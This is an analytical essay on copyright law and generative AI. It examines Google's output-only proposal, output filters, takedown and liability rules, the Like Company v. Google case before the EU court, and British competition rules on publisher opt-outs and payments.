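If Stability keeps its model on servers abroad, Getty may have little to sue over in Britain except the pictures British users receive. The output-only rule would put most copyright owners in a similar position. Google thinks this is enough protection, because owners could still sue over an output that copies their work or have it taken down. But they would first have to find the output, prove that it copies their work, and identify someone who is liable for it.

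### Proving that an output is a copy

A copyright owner who sues over an AI output in an American court still has to prove access to her work and substantial similarity to its protected parts. Access matters because someone who wrote a poem identical to an existing one without ever having come across the original would not infringe its copyright.

Google wants the test to be whether an output copies an existing work "regardless of how it was created", but a court can't always tell a copy from a coincidence without asking how the output was made. Three hundred words matching a novel are enough to show copying, but eight matching notes of a melody or a similar picture of a lighthouse at dusk are not. In those cases the owner also needs evidence of access, which with a generative model normally means that the work was in the training data or that the system fetched it from the web. Enforcing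 a rule about outputs can therefore depend on information about training data, which developers often keep secret. Google has argued in Europe against new duties to report this information.

Federal courts in California compare the two works twice. They first set aside whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as facts and stock scenes, and compare what is left, usually with help from experts. A jury then decides whether an ordinary person would find the works similar overall, a question on which two sensible juries could easily disagree.

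Copyright does not protect facts because otherwise the first newspaper to report a fire would own the news of it. It does not protect style for much the same reason, since the first person to paint in a new manner could otherwise stop everyone who came later from painting that way.

An output can still infringe without repeating any sentence from the original. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the New York cases against OpenAI, refused to dismiss authors' claims over what ChatGPT had written. He thought a jury could find that one output, a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, was substantially similar to the novel. He left the question of fair use for later. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. Copyright can protect characters themselves, so a new picture of Vader on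 a beach could infringe even though it copies no frame of any film.

Google's test, whether an output "actually copies" a work, could be read to cover both cases. The filters it recommends would probably miss them.

### Exact copies and close ones

A filter for exact copies compares each answer with a store of existing works before the user sees it, and blocks the answer if it finds a long enough match. Pictures and recordings need other techniques, because resizing a picture changes nearly every number in the file. In Google's transcript of the Singapore speech, Walker describes the company's filters as "modality-specific", meaning that text, images and audio each get their own.

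These filters rarely block original writing, because long matches hardly ever happen by chance, but they can block lawful copying. A student might quote a verse of a song in an essay, or paste in her own published article and ask for corrections, and the filter can't detect that either use is allowed.

Output filters also miss a lot of infringement. A filter that looks for 50 consecutive matching words would pass a whole novel if the model had changed one word in every forty. It would pass a translation too, although translating a novel without permission is clearly infringement.

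Google's objection to filters that test for similarity has some merit here. A filter strict enough to block the *Game of Thrones* summary would probably block many book reports too. When a filter wrongly blocks an answer, the user may never learn why and cannot appeal to a judge.

Rights holders can reply that Google already automates judgments of this kind. On YouTube, its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference files from copyright owners. It can recognise altered recordings and, in some cases, new performances of the same tune. The owner can then block the video or take the advertising money, and the uploader can dispute the match. Content ID makes many mistakes, but Google evidently prefers it to waiting for a notice about every video.

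Content ID is an imperfect comparison, since it mostly looks for particular recordings and doesn't judge whether one novel is too much like another. But a mistake also does less harm in a chatbot, which can replace a wrongly blocked picture in a few seconds, whereas a wrongly blocked video is somebody's finished work. That seems a good reason to make filters more cautious than Google proposes, at least for well-known characters and for works whose owners have supplied a reference copy. Small owners would also need access to the system, because a filter does little for an independent illustrator if it has no copies of her work to compare against.

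### One song lyric in one private chat

Google relies on "standard reporting and takedown mechanisms" for whatever the filters miss. Suppose a man planning a wedding asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics, and it reproduces all of them from its training data.

When a chatbot reproduces a song lyric for a user, the songwriter doesn't see it. The user has no reason to complain and may not know whether the words are right. The company may keep a record of the conversation, but it won't know that the answer was a copy unless it checks. The songwriter's publisher can type in the same question, as GEMA did in Munich, and learn that the model can produce the lyric, but not how many other people have received it.

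A copyright holder needs the AI company's own records to find out whether a model has reproduced its work for other users, and getting them takes a lawsuit. In the New York litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations so that the plaintiffs could look for copies of their work. OpenAI objected that most of the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that its users expected privacy. The objection was fair, but it shows how hard it is to police outputs from outside the company. A single songwriter can't afford the kind of search that a newspaper group can.

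If the publisher finds out, it could send a takedown notice, but Congress wrote the American takedown law in 1998 with websites in mind. A notice must identify the infringing material and give the service enough information to locate it, which normally means a web address. A private chat has no address that an outsider could know. The law also protects services against claims over material stored at a user's direction, and it is doubtful that this covers an answer written by the company's own model.

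A cooperative company could delete the lyric from the user's chat history, but by then he has probably printed it. More importantly, the deletion doesn't change the model. When YouTube removes a video, it is gone for everyone who follows the link, but after a chatbot company removes an answer, the next person to ask gets a new copy that didn't exist when the publisher sent its notice.

To stop the next copy, the company would have to add the lyric to its filter, train the model to refuse such requests, or remove the song from the training data and retrain. Filtering is easy enough for exact copies. A workable version of Google's proposal might therefore require a provider to block near-exact copies of a work in every later answer once its owner reports it. The guardrails that Anthropic agreed to maintain for the music publishers do something similar. But such a rule would be a duty to filter,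 and Google told the European Commission in July that lawmakers shouldn't impose one.

Takedown works much better once an output leaves the chat. If somebody uploads an infringing song to a streaming service or sells an infringing novel in an online shop, the copy has a web address that the copyright owner can report in the usual way. Much of the commercial damage from infringing outputs would presumably come from such copies. Private use remains a gap in enforcement, which matters most for things people want only once, such as a lyric, a recipe or a news story.

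### The user, the provider and the typewriter

Enforcement also requires someone to be liable for the lyric. Direct infringement means making the copy oneself, and American courts ask whose act caused it. In 2008 an appeals court held that when a cable company's customer recorded a programme on the company's own machines, the customer who pressed the button made the recording. In the same case, the court refused to count a stream held for 1.2 seconds as a copy.

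Google can argue that chatbot users, too, initiate the outputs they receive. According to Google's transcript, Walker told his Singapore audience that it doesn't matter whether someone creates a work with "a pencil or a typewriter, a personal computer or an AI tool". An infringing output is infringing either way, he said, and the law should focus on how people use the tool.

The first part of this is right, but it doesn't settle who pays. That should depend a good deal on what the user asked for. If he uploads an illustrator's picture and tells the model to copy it with a different background, he has chosen the work and supplied it, so the typewriter comparison is reasonable. If he asks for a song by name, he has chosen it, but the provider's system supplies the words. If he asks for an original song about growing old and gets most of "Forever Young", he has neither chosen the song nor supplied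 it, and the comparison fails because a typewriter produces only what its user types.

In that last case, blaming the user would be unjust and useless. American copyright law doesn't require intent, so he could be liable for an infringement he had no way of detecting. The provider chose the training data, trained the model and decided which filters to run. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that ChatGPT produced from simple prompts. This seems a better rule than Walker's for prompts of that kind, but it would be a poor rule when the user uploads the picture.

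The cable company's case also helps Google less than it might seem, because customers chose a particular programme and the machine recorded whatever was on, without composing anything itself.

### Cox v. Sony

When an American court decides that the user made the copy, the copyright owner can still try to hold the company responsible for helping. The Supreme Court made such claims much harder to win in March 2026, in a case that did not involve AI.

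Some subscribers of Cox Communications, an internet provider, shared songs illegally, and an agent for the record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about them over roughly two years. Cox cut off very few of them. Sony and other labels sued, and in 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because it kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

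The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. Continuing to provide the service while knowing about the infringement is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement, or that it tailored the service to infringement so that it has no substantial lawful use.

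A general chatbot easily passes this test, because it has many lawful uses and no sensible company would promote it as a tool for infringement. Even after a hundred notices about the same song, a provider might not be contributorily liable for the next copy. Contributory infringement claims, such as those brought by The New York Times against OpenAI and by music publishers against Anthropic, now look weak, except perhaps against a service that markets itself on imitating particular artists.

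The decision also weakens takedown. A company that isn't liable for infringement it merely knows about has less need for the takedown law's protection, so it has less reason to act on a notice. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with Thomas's reasoning, objected that his rule would make that protection obsolete. Thomas answered that the law created defences for service providers and did not make anyone liable. The system that Google calls "established" is now weaker in the United States than it was when most of the AI lawsuits began.

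Copyright owners can also claim vicarious liability against a company that could have stopped the infringement and profited directly from it. The appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox, whose subscribers paid the same fee whether they infringed or not. Many chatbot users likewise pay a flat fee, or pay nothing.

Cox v. Sony, however, covers only liability for other people's infringement. Cox carried songs that its subscribers already had, while a chatbot company's own system produces the lyric. If courts decide that the provider made the copy, Thomas's rule doesn't protect it. Owners will therefore put most of their effort into proving direct infringement, and a great deal of money could depend on whether courts accept the typewriter comparison.

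If Google also won that argument, training would be lawful, and the provider would be liable neither for making an infringing copy nor for helping the user make one. A songwriter whose lyrics were copied could then sue only the user, who might be someone looking for words to use at a wedding. An output-only rule is defensible only if someone with the power to prevent infringing outputs is liable for them, so Google can't fairly ask for that rule and also ask to be exempt from liability for outputs.

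### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

Outputs and inputs are hardest to separate in grounding, where a system copies an article to write an answer about it. The EU's highest court is considering this in Like Company v. Google, its first case about generative AI.

Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including one with free local news about Lake Balaton, and earns its money from advertisements. On 21 July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake, which he said had been his dream for more than 20 years. Some time later an unknown user asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article in Hungarian. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the reply. The chatbot wrote of a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres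 of water, and of critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article said none of this. (A pool with those dimensions would hold up to 1,875 cubic metres.)

Like Company sued in Budapest over the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024, and over the training of the models behind it. It relied on a separate right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. That right lets publishers control copying and making available much as copyright does, but it excludes "very short extracts". According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, the company argued that the answers went beyond short extracts and replaced visits to its site. It also argued that the mining exception didn't cover the training, because the training caused economic harm and had no proper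 scientific purpose.

A Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two about AI training and two about chatbot answers. The Court's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as one over a chatbot displaying text "partially identical" to a publisher's website. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the connection between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best", although it predicted that the Court would have to answer those questions some day.

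At the hearing, one of the judges asked whether Google accepted that a chatbot might reproduce memorised text. According to Hong's report for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer said that statistical systems can't completely rule it out, but that there was no evidence this model had reproduced particular articles. That concession is sensible, and it also means accepting that filters and careful training won't catch everything.

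### Szpunar on training

An Advocate General is an independent adviser who tells the judges how he would decide a case before they deliberate. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the training questions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and in his view training isn't an "online use" of a press publication anyway.

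He answered them anyway, for completeness. He wrote that the EU's mining exception generally permits developers to train language models on protected works. This is the most authoritative support yet for the view that "mining" includes training generative AI.

Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that the permission applies only if developers do not collect from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, do not get around technical protection, and respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar named robots.txt and Google-Extended among the ways to opt out. Google's policy lead had told the House of Lords that Google-Extended was not a copyright control. If Szpunar is right, Google-Extended can work as one in Europe, because a developer that ignored it would lose the exception.

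Szpunar also checked the exception against the "three-step test", an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He thought training passed, even though he accepted that a market in training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue (Schrepel, 2026, *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*). He also thought that licensing works one by one would be expensive, as Google has said. He thought copyright doesn't protect anyone from competition as such, and Judge Alsup made much the same point in the Bartz case.

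But Szpunar's reasoning starts from a premise that Google rejects. Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, states in a heading that using protected works for training "involves acts of reproduction". A developer therefore needs the exception to excuse those acts. This premise conflicts with Walker's claim that copyright has always focused on outputs, as *Sega v. Accolade* did. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study that Google funded, had argued that training as such is not reproduction.

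Szpunar treats "the trained model in itself" separately from the copies that developers make before and during training. Lemley and Cooper think the legality of many language models may depend on whether a model is a copy, but this case probably won't settle that question. Szpunar warned in his introduction that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional, and if the judges follow his main advice, they won't rule on training or on the model. The Munich decisions against OpenAI and Suno would then remain the leading European rulings on whether weights contain a work, subject to their appeals.

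### Szpunar on grounding

Szpunar thought the court should focus on the chatbot's answers. A system that fetches an article to answer a question makes an online use of it, so the publishers' right applies. Whether the use infringes depends on how the system got the article and what it does with the words.

Copying an article infringes if the chatbot got round a paywall or another effective barrier to reach it. If the page was open to anyone, infringement depends on what the chatbot's answer reuses. The answer may repeat the article's facts, because the publisher's right protects its investment and doesn't give it a monopoly on the news. It may not reuse the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he added that a provider also generally infringes the right of making available when the article's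 expression is systematically recognisable in answers to questions about it.

Rijo notes that, on Szpunar's view, paraphrase alone does not put an answer beyond the law's reach. Bonadio and Guadamuz had argued that paraphrased summaries fall outside the publishers' right if they keep to very short extracts, and Szpunar agreed only in part. His test still leaves much open to dispute, since two editors could easily disagree on when a reader no longer needs the original. For example, a reader who only wanted to know whether the dolphins were coming would need one sentence, and that sentence would state a fact.

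He took a position between Walker's and strict liability on whether the user or the provider is responsible. The provider is responsible if infringing uses are inherent to its business model, or if it hasn't taken suitable steps to counter them credibly and effectively. A company with good filters could therefore escape liability for an occasional copy, but one that did nothing could not blame its users. For the lyric in the private chat, this is a better rule than *Cox* or the typewriter comparison, because it holds a company responsible if it can prevent further copies and doesn't try.

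In this particular case, Szpunar thought the dolphin answer probably didn't infringe. The pool it described was invented, so that detail can hardly have come from the article. He also thought Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place. Schrepel, who writes about competition law, is sceptical of claims like this. He counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, including this one, and finds that 18 cite no source. The claim about Google's measures matters because, under Szpunar's test, a provider with adequate measures may not be liable. A court should check how often Gemini's answers reproduce articles before accepting it.

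### How far the opinion supports Google

*An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) criticised Szpunar's questions at the hearing and raised in its title the possibility that the case might end the distinction between inputs and outputs. The opinion mostly keeps that distinction. Under it, training is generally free if the developer meets the conditions, while answers face closer scrutiny. The hidden copy a chatbot makes when it fetches an openly available page is also free if the chatbot reports only the facts. This is very close to the principle in Google's paper and gives Walker much of the "right to ground" he asked for in Singapore.

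Szpunar disagrees with Google's proposal about conduct that precedes an AI's output. A developer that trains on a pirate library infringes even if its model never repeats a line, as does a chatbot that bypasses a paywall and then reports only facts. In both cases the copyright owner has a claim that the output-only rule would deny, because no output infringes.

His test for outputs is also stricter than Google would like. An answer can infringe without being an exact copy, and a provider with no credible way of preventing such answers may be liable for them. That would push Google towards the kind of filter it says it shouldn't have to build.

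Google welcomed the opinion's position on training. Its spokesperson, quoted in *Setback for Google* (Kitson, 2026), said the opinion recognised that EU law permits training on publicly available information, and stressed that Gemini creates "original outputs rather than replicating content". The European Publishers Council focused more on Gemini's answers, saying that letting a search engine index an article isn't the same as authorising a substitute for it. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* had already warned the judges that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service, still without creators' consent or a fair share of the money for them.

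The opinion doesn't bind the court, though the court follows its advisers more often than not. It had not ruled by early December 2026. After the ruling, the Hungarian court will still have to apply the answer to the facts of the dolphin case. That case concerns the press publishers' right, so the judgment won't directly decide what a novelist could claim, although a novelist's right relies on the same definition of reproduction.

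American law on grounding is less developed. The U.S. Copyright Office thought grounding was less likely than training to be transformative when a system summarises the articles it retrieves. In November 2025 a New York judge let news publishers proceed with claims against the AI company Cohere, partly over summaries that they said were close enough to replace their articles. She decided only that the claims could proceed, and the court has yet to rule on fair use. An American court could reach much the same result as Szpunar, since under the fourth fair use factor courts also consider whether people still need the original. The first factor makes grounding harder for Google to defend than training, because a newspaper publishes an article to tell people the news and a grounded chatbot often fetches it for the same purpose.

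Google also argued in Luxembourg that a publisher that leaves an article open to everyone has implicitly agreed to let chatbots use it. Szpunar rejected this argument. As Schrepel reports, he pointed out that Google uses the same bots to gather pages for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may also disappear from search results.

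## Do opt-outs and payments give rights holders a real choice?

Google offers some opt-out settings to publishers who want to stay in search but out of its AI, and it voluntarily pays some publishers. In its June paper, Google wrote that such controls "enable markets to work". The theory that an owner who can refuse has something to sell is reasonable, but it depends on how much AI use an opt-out prevents and what a publisher loses by opting out.

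### What Google-Extended covers

A website's operator can use the Google-Extended opt-out by adding a couple of lines to robots.txt, for the whole site or for chosen directories. Google defended this approach to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, as simple, scalable and already familiar to publishers.

According to Google's documentation, Google-Extended controls only what Google does with a site's text, which its ordinary crawlers collect. The setting covers both training future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, a service for businesses that build on Google's models. A publisher can't opt out of one without the other. Marie Haynes, a search consultant, points out that the Gemini app won't recommend links to a site that uses Google-Extended to opt out, so a newspaper that objects only to training also loses any readers the app would have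 sent it.

According to Search Engine Journal, Google-Extended didn't keep a site out of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, or AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of search. This was a large gap, since AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

The setting also applies only to the operator's own site, not to copies of its work elsewhere. It does not remove text from models Google has already trained.

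Other developers may ignore robots.txt. Brooker reports that one publishing executive had seen AI companies ignore the file and scrape his site more than 12 million times in three months. Google isn't to blame for that, but its proposal, unlike EU law, would make respecting an opt-out voluntary for every developer.

### The 80 billion tokens

The best evidence on how Google treated opt-outs comes from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, testified in May 2025. Bloomberg reported his testimony in a story reprinted by the Deccan Herald.

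A government lawyer showed Collins an internal document dated 26 August 2024. It recorded that Google had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens by filtering out material that publishers had opted out of AI training. Judge Amit Mehta asked whether publishers' opt-outs had removed 50%, and Collins said they had, according to Search Engine World.

Collins also said the opt-out covered only DeepMind's work. The lawyer asked whether Google's search division, once it had Gemini, could train the model on the data publishers had withheld. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied, according to Futurism's *Permission Planted*. As Pixel Envy's *Publisher Opt-Outs Affected Half of Google’s A.I. Training* points out, a publisher that wanted to appear in Google's search results therefore had to accept the possibility of some AI training.

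Some coverage claimed more than the testimony supported. Futurism wrote that Google was still training on the 80 billion tokens, but in the quoted exchange Collins confirmed only that the search division could do so. Search Engine World took the figure to mean that half the web had tried to opt out. But large models train on trillions of tokens, so the document presumably described only part of Gemini's data, and a few big publishers could account for much of what Google removed.

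The testimony helps Google by showing that DeepMind honoured opt-outs even though it lost data by doing so. But it also weakens Google's warning that a duty to ask permission would end AI innovation, since Google gave up half of a large dataset and kept releasing competitive models. A publisher reading about Google-Extended would also hardly have guessed that another part of Google could still use the publisher's articles.

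On its help page, Google now advises site owners to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models that generate AI answers in Search.

### Britain's requirement

The change followed pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025 the CMA gave Google, which handles more than 90% of British searches, "strategic market status" in search. This legal designation lets the CMA set rules for a dominant company's conduct.

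On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority imposed the first such rule, explained in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must let publishers withhold their pages from training and grounding, both in Search and in its other AI services. It must also give them figures on how people use their content in AI search answers, and take reasonable steps to credit and link to them. A "publisher" is anyone who makes content available on the web, so an illustrator with her own site qualifies. The rule protects publishers in any country, but only for AI answers shown to people in Britain.

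Google had argued against including fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Publishers replied that Google could then fine-tune a model on articles it wasn't allowed to use for grounding. The CMA agreed with the publishers, which should close the gap Collins described, at least for new material.

Google also doesn't have to remove anything it added to a model before a publisher opted out. It told the CMA that removal wouldn't be feasible. Google can't pay someone else to crawl an opted-out site, but it can use open-source datasets, on the grounds that they are available to everyone. If Common Crawl's archive counts as one, a newspaper could opt out with Google and still have old copies of its articles in Google's training data.

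Publishers also asked for separate settings for training and grounding. Google objected that they would be "free-riding" if they accepted the traffic from grounded answers but refused the training that makes those answers possible. The CMA didn't require the split outside Search. Google's objection is hard to reconcile with its claim that training texts are often interchangeable.

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so they could block one themselves without relying on Google to obey a setting. The CMA thought settings would be about as effective and more proportionate, because it would have to monitor how Google used the pages either way.

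The main obligations took effect on 3 December 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Controls for individual pages must follow by 3 March 2027. Google had told the CMA that these controls would require it to recrawl pages constantly, but the CMA saw no evidence of that.

### The new setting in Search Console

On the day the CMA announced its rule, Google began testing a new setting in Search Console, its tool for website owners. The setting lets a site stay in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Google's Discover feed, or leave all of them. Sites stay in by default, PPC Land notes. According to Something Inc., a marketing agency, the worldwide rollout finished on 31 August and the setting applied to a whole site or other registered property, not to single pages. It doesn't cover training or, as 9to5Google points out, the Gemini app.

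A publisher now has four main ways to limit what Google does with its pages:

| Setting | What it stops | What the site gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Noindex | Appearing in Google Search at all | All its search traffic |
| Nosnippet | Text previews and use in AI Overviews | Clicks from readers who want a preview |
| Google-Extended | Gemini training; grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Links in the Gemini app |
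| Search Console setting | Appearing in and grounding AI answers in Search | Traffic from those answers |

Until June, a site that wanted to avoid AI Overviews had to use one of the first two. Nosnippet could greatly reduce a site's traffic. In 2019 Kent Walker warned that showing only titles, addresses and thumbnails would reduce clicks by 45%, according to Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines*. The new setting is an improvement because Google promises not to use it as a ranking signal in ordinary search results.

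### Why publishers hesitate to use it

If a local newspaper reports that a hospital ward is closing and then opts out, Google can still write an AI Overview from a rival's report, since nobody owns the facts. Readers still see a summary, but it no longer links to the newspaper.

If every source opted out, Google would have nothing to summarise and would need to offer them something. But each publisher does best if it stays while the others leave. The opt-out therefore gives little bargaining power to publishers whose news is also available elsewhere, and more to those with exclusive reporting.

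The traffic figures show why publishers are worried, but not whether they should opt out. PPC Land cites a February 2026 study of 300,000 search terms by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. The study found that top-ranking pages had a 58% lower click-through rate where an AI Overview appeared. This is a correlation, and Google may show more summaries for questions people can settle without clicking. Even if the summaries caused the whole drop, a publisher that opted out wouldn't get those readers back, because the summary would usually still appear.

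Publishers have also had to decide without knowing how many readers AI answers send them. When Google finished the rollout, its new reports showed how often a site appeared in AI answers but not how often readers clicked through to it. The CMA's rule requires click figures. A month before the deadline, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google had nothing to announce about click reporting.

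Some publishers fear retaliation too. The CMA forbids Google to demote sites that opt out, and it added a provision against punishing them in other countries for using the opt-out in Britain. A less direct penalty may still be possible. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they leave AI Overviews (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). This could be innocent, since a scheme that pays sites for contributing to AI answers would have little reason to pay those that don't appear in them. Excluding publishers from a deal about something else, such as an archive, would be harder to justify.

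Tobitt's headline comes from a London panel in June, where senior publishers heard that it would be a "travesty" if none of them tried the opt-out. Being the first newspaper to try it is harder than recommending it. The company Prorata sponsored the panel, and one of Prorata's founders spoke there.

### What Google will pay for

Roxanne Carter told British lawmakers that Google pays for access and not for training. According to Digiday, she indicated that it might buy things such as archives, data feeds, and work that its owner has opted out of training.

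The last item makes the opt-out more valuable, because Google can use an article for free by default but might pay for it if the publisher opts out. Only owners who know about Google-Extended can try to get paid this way.

Carter also divided grounded answers into two kinds, according to Digiday. Google calls an answer "non-expressive" if it contains no brand, link or credit to a source, and thinks such an answer involves no copyright and needs no payment. An "expressive" answer names or links to its source, and Google might pay for it.

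This distinction is strange, because a chatbot that copied three paragraphs of an article without credit would still be copying them. It would also give Google a financial reason to leave out the credits that the CMA wants it to provide. Digiday was summarising oral evidence, so Google's full position may be more careful. Carter did not clearly say whether publishers could leave AI Overviews and stay in search, and referred instead to Google's talks with the CMA.

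Google has paid for news in other ways for years. It says it has commercial partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers, covering extended display rights and content delivery methods. It has also been testing AI summaries of articles in Google News with a smaller group.

On 25 June 2026, the day Walker announced the policy paper, The Information reported that Google was asking participants in this pilot for broad rights over their content, possibly including the right to train AI models on it. It also reported that publishers that refused to join would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for appearing in Google News, because Google planned to end that older programme. The story, which PYMNTS summarises in *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026), relied on one unnamed source. Google told The Information that it was expanding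 its partnerships as people's news preferences changed.

If the report is right, Google is asking for a permission it says it doesn't need for open web pages. It may want legal protection in case it loses in court, or it may want articles from behind paywalls. A publisher would have trouble pricing that permission because Google bundles it with everything else.

*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes a different pilot, the "AI contribution pilot", which pays for individual contributions. Google pays when it judges that a site's content has "significantly" contributed to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. The site's owner sees a monthly earnings figure in Search Console, but no detailed explanation of how Google calculated it. Owners can leave at any time.

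Google has approached at least dozens of publishers, including many outside news. The scheme has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers. One person described it to Davies and Guaglione as "quite black box", and critics called it a legal fig leaf. Google calls it an early-stage pilot for learning how to reward good content. The company has not published what it pays under either pilot.

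### A market, or Google's terms?

Google can say that all this shows a market developing without a duty to ask permission, and that young markets often start with vague pilots and undisclosed prices. It pays for archives because it can't get them otherwise, and for new pages because a model trained last year has no information about later events. If its offers are too low, publishers can refuse them, and they can now leave AI Overviews without losing their search ranking.

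Evidence also suggests that stronger copyright wouldn't produce much better deals. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that EU law already lets press publishers refuse the use of their work or demand a fee, but that Google's bargaining power had undermined this right. They were arguing for compulsory licensing, but their example also supports Google's position on copyright, because it suggests that the obstacle is market power, which a right to refuse doesn't remove.

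The deals may instead reflect Google's control of search traffic. Google decides which contributions count, what they are worth and how much to reveal. A seller in an ordinary market could check the figures or find another buyer, but British publishers have no other large source of search traffic. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance told Digiday that Google's opt-out tools were "deliberately weak".

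The history of the Search Console setting, the most useful choice publishers have, supports this reading. On the day the CMA opened its consultation in January, Google said it was exploring such an opt-out. It started testing one on the day the CMA made it compulsory. In between, a senior Google executive called it a "huge engineering project". Perhaps Google would have built it without the order, but AI Overviews had been running for two years by the time testing began.

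Google could accept that and still defend its copyright proposal, since competition law fixed a competition problem without changing copyright. This is its best answer, but the British rule applies only to Google and only to answers shown in Britain, although Google chose to offer the setting worldwide. The rule also doesn't require payment, which the CMA may address in further measures. The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025. Australia has proposed charging large platforms 2.25% of their Australian revenue if they don't make deals with news publishers.

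Both readings are probably right about different things. A publisher with a locked archive can offer it to several AI companies or withhold it from all of them, so that arrangement looks like a market. The second reading fits open pages in Google Search better. Most novelists, songwriters and illustrators have little role in either case, because whoever runs the website controls Google's settings and receives many of its payments.

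### Figures that would decide between them

The number of sites that opt out is weak evidence by itself of whether publishers have a real choice. If few leave AI Overviews, the rest may be satisfied, or they may be afraid of losing search traffic. A comparison with Google-Extended would help, because sites that use that setting lose much less traffic. If thousands of publishers withhold their work from training but stay in AI Overviews, a likely explanation is that they depend on search traffic, though some may object more to training. The CMA will require Google to report how many publishers use each control and expects Google to publish a summary. The first report is due by 3 January 2027.

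Publishers can measure part of the effect on traffic themselves once page-level controls arrive. A newspaper could exclude a random half of its articles from AI answers for a few months and compare the clicks. That would show how much traffic one publisher loses by opting out, but not how much publishers as a whole lose to AI Overviews, since the summaries would still appear. Measuring that total loss would require Google to turn the summaries off for a random sample of searches and publish the effect on clicks. Google could easily run that test, and the CMA has the power to demand information from it.

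Payments would be the most direct evidence of whether rights holders have a real choice. If the market is working, Google should offer more to win back a valuable publisher that opts out, and its offers should roughly match those from AI companies that don't control the publisher's search traffic. If Google's control of that traffic lets it set the terms, publishers that leave will get no better offer, and those that stay will accept less from Google than they get elsewhere for similar rights. The CMA says it will watch for new deals between Google and publishers, but it will learn little from the number of deals unless it also sees the prices and the rights each publisher gave up.
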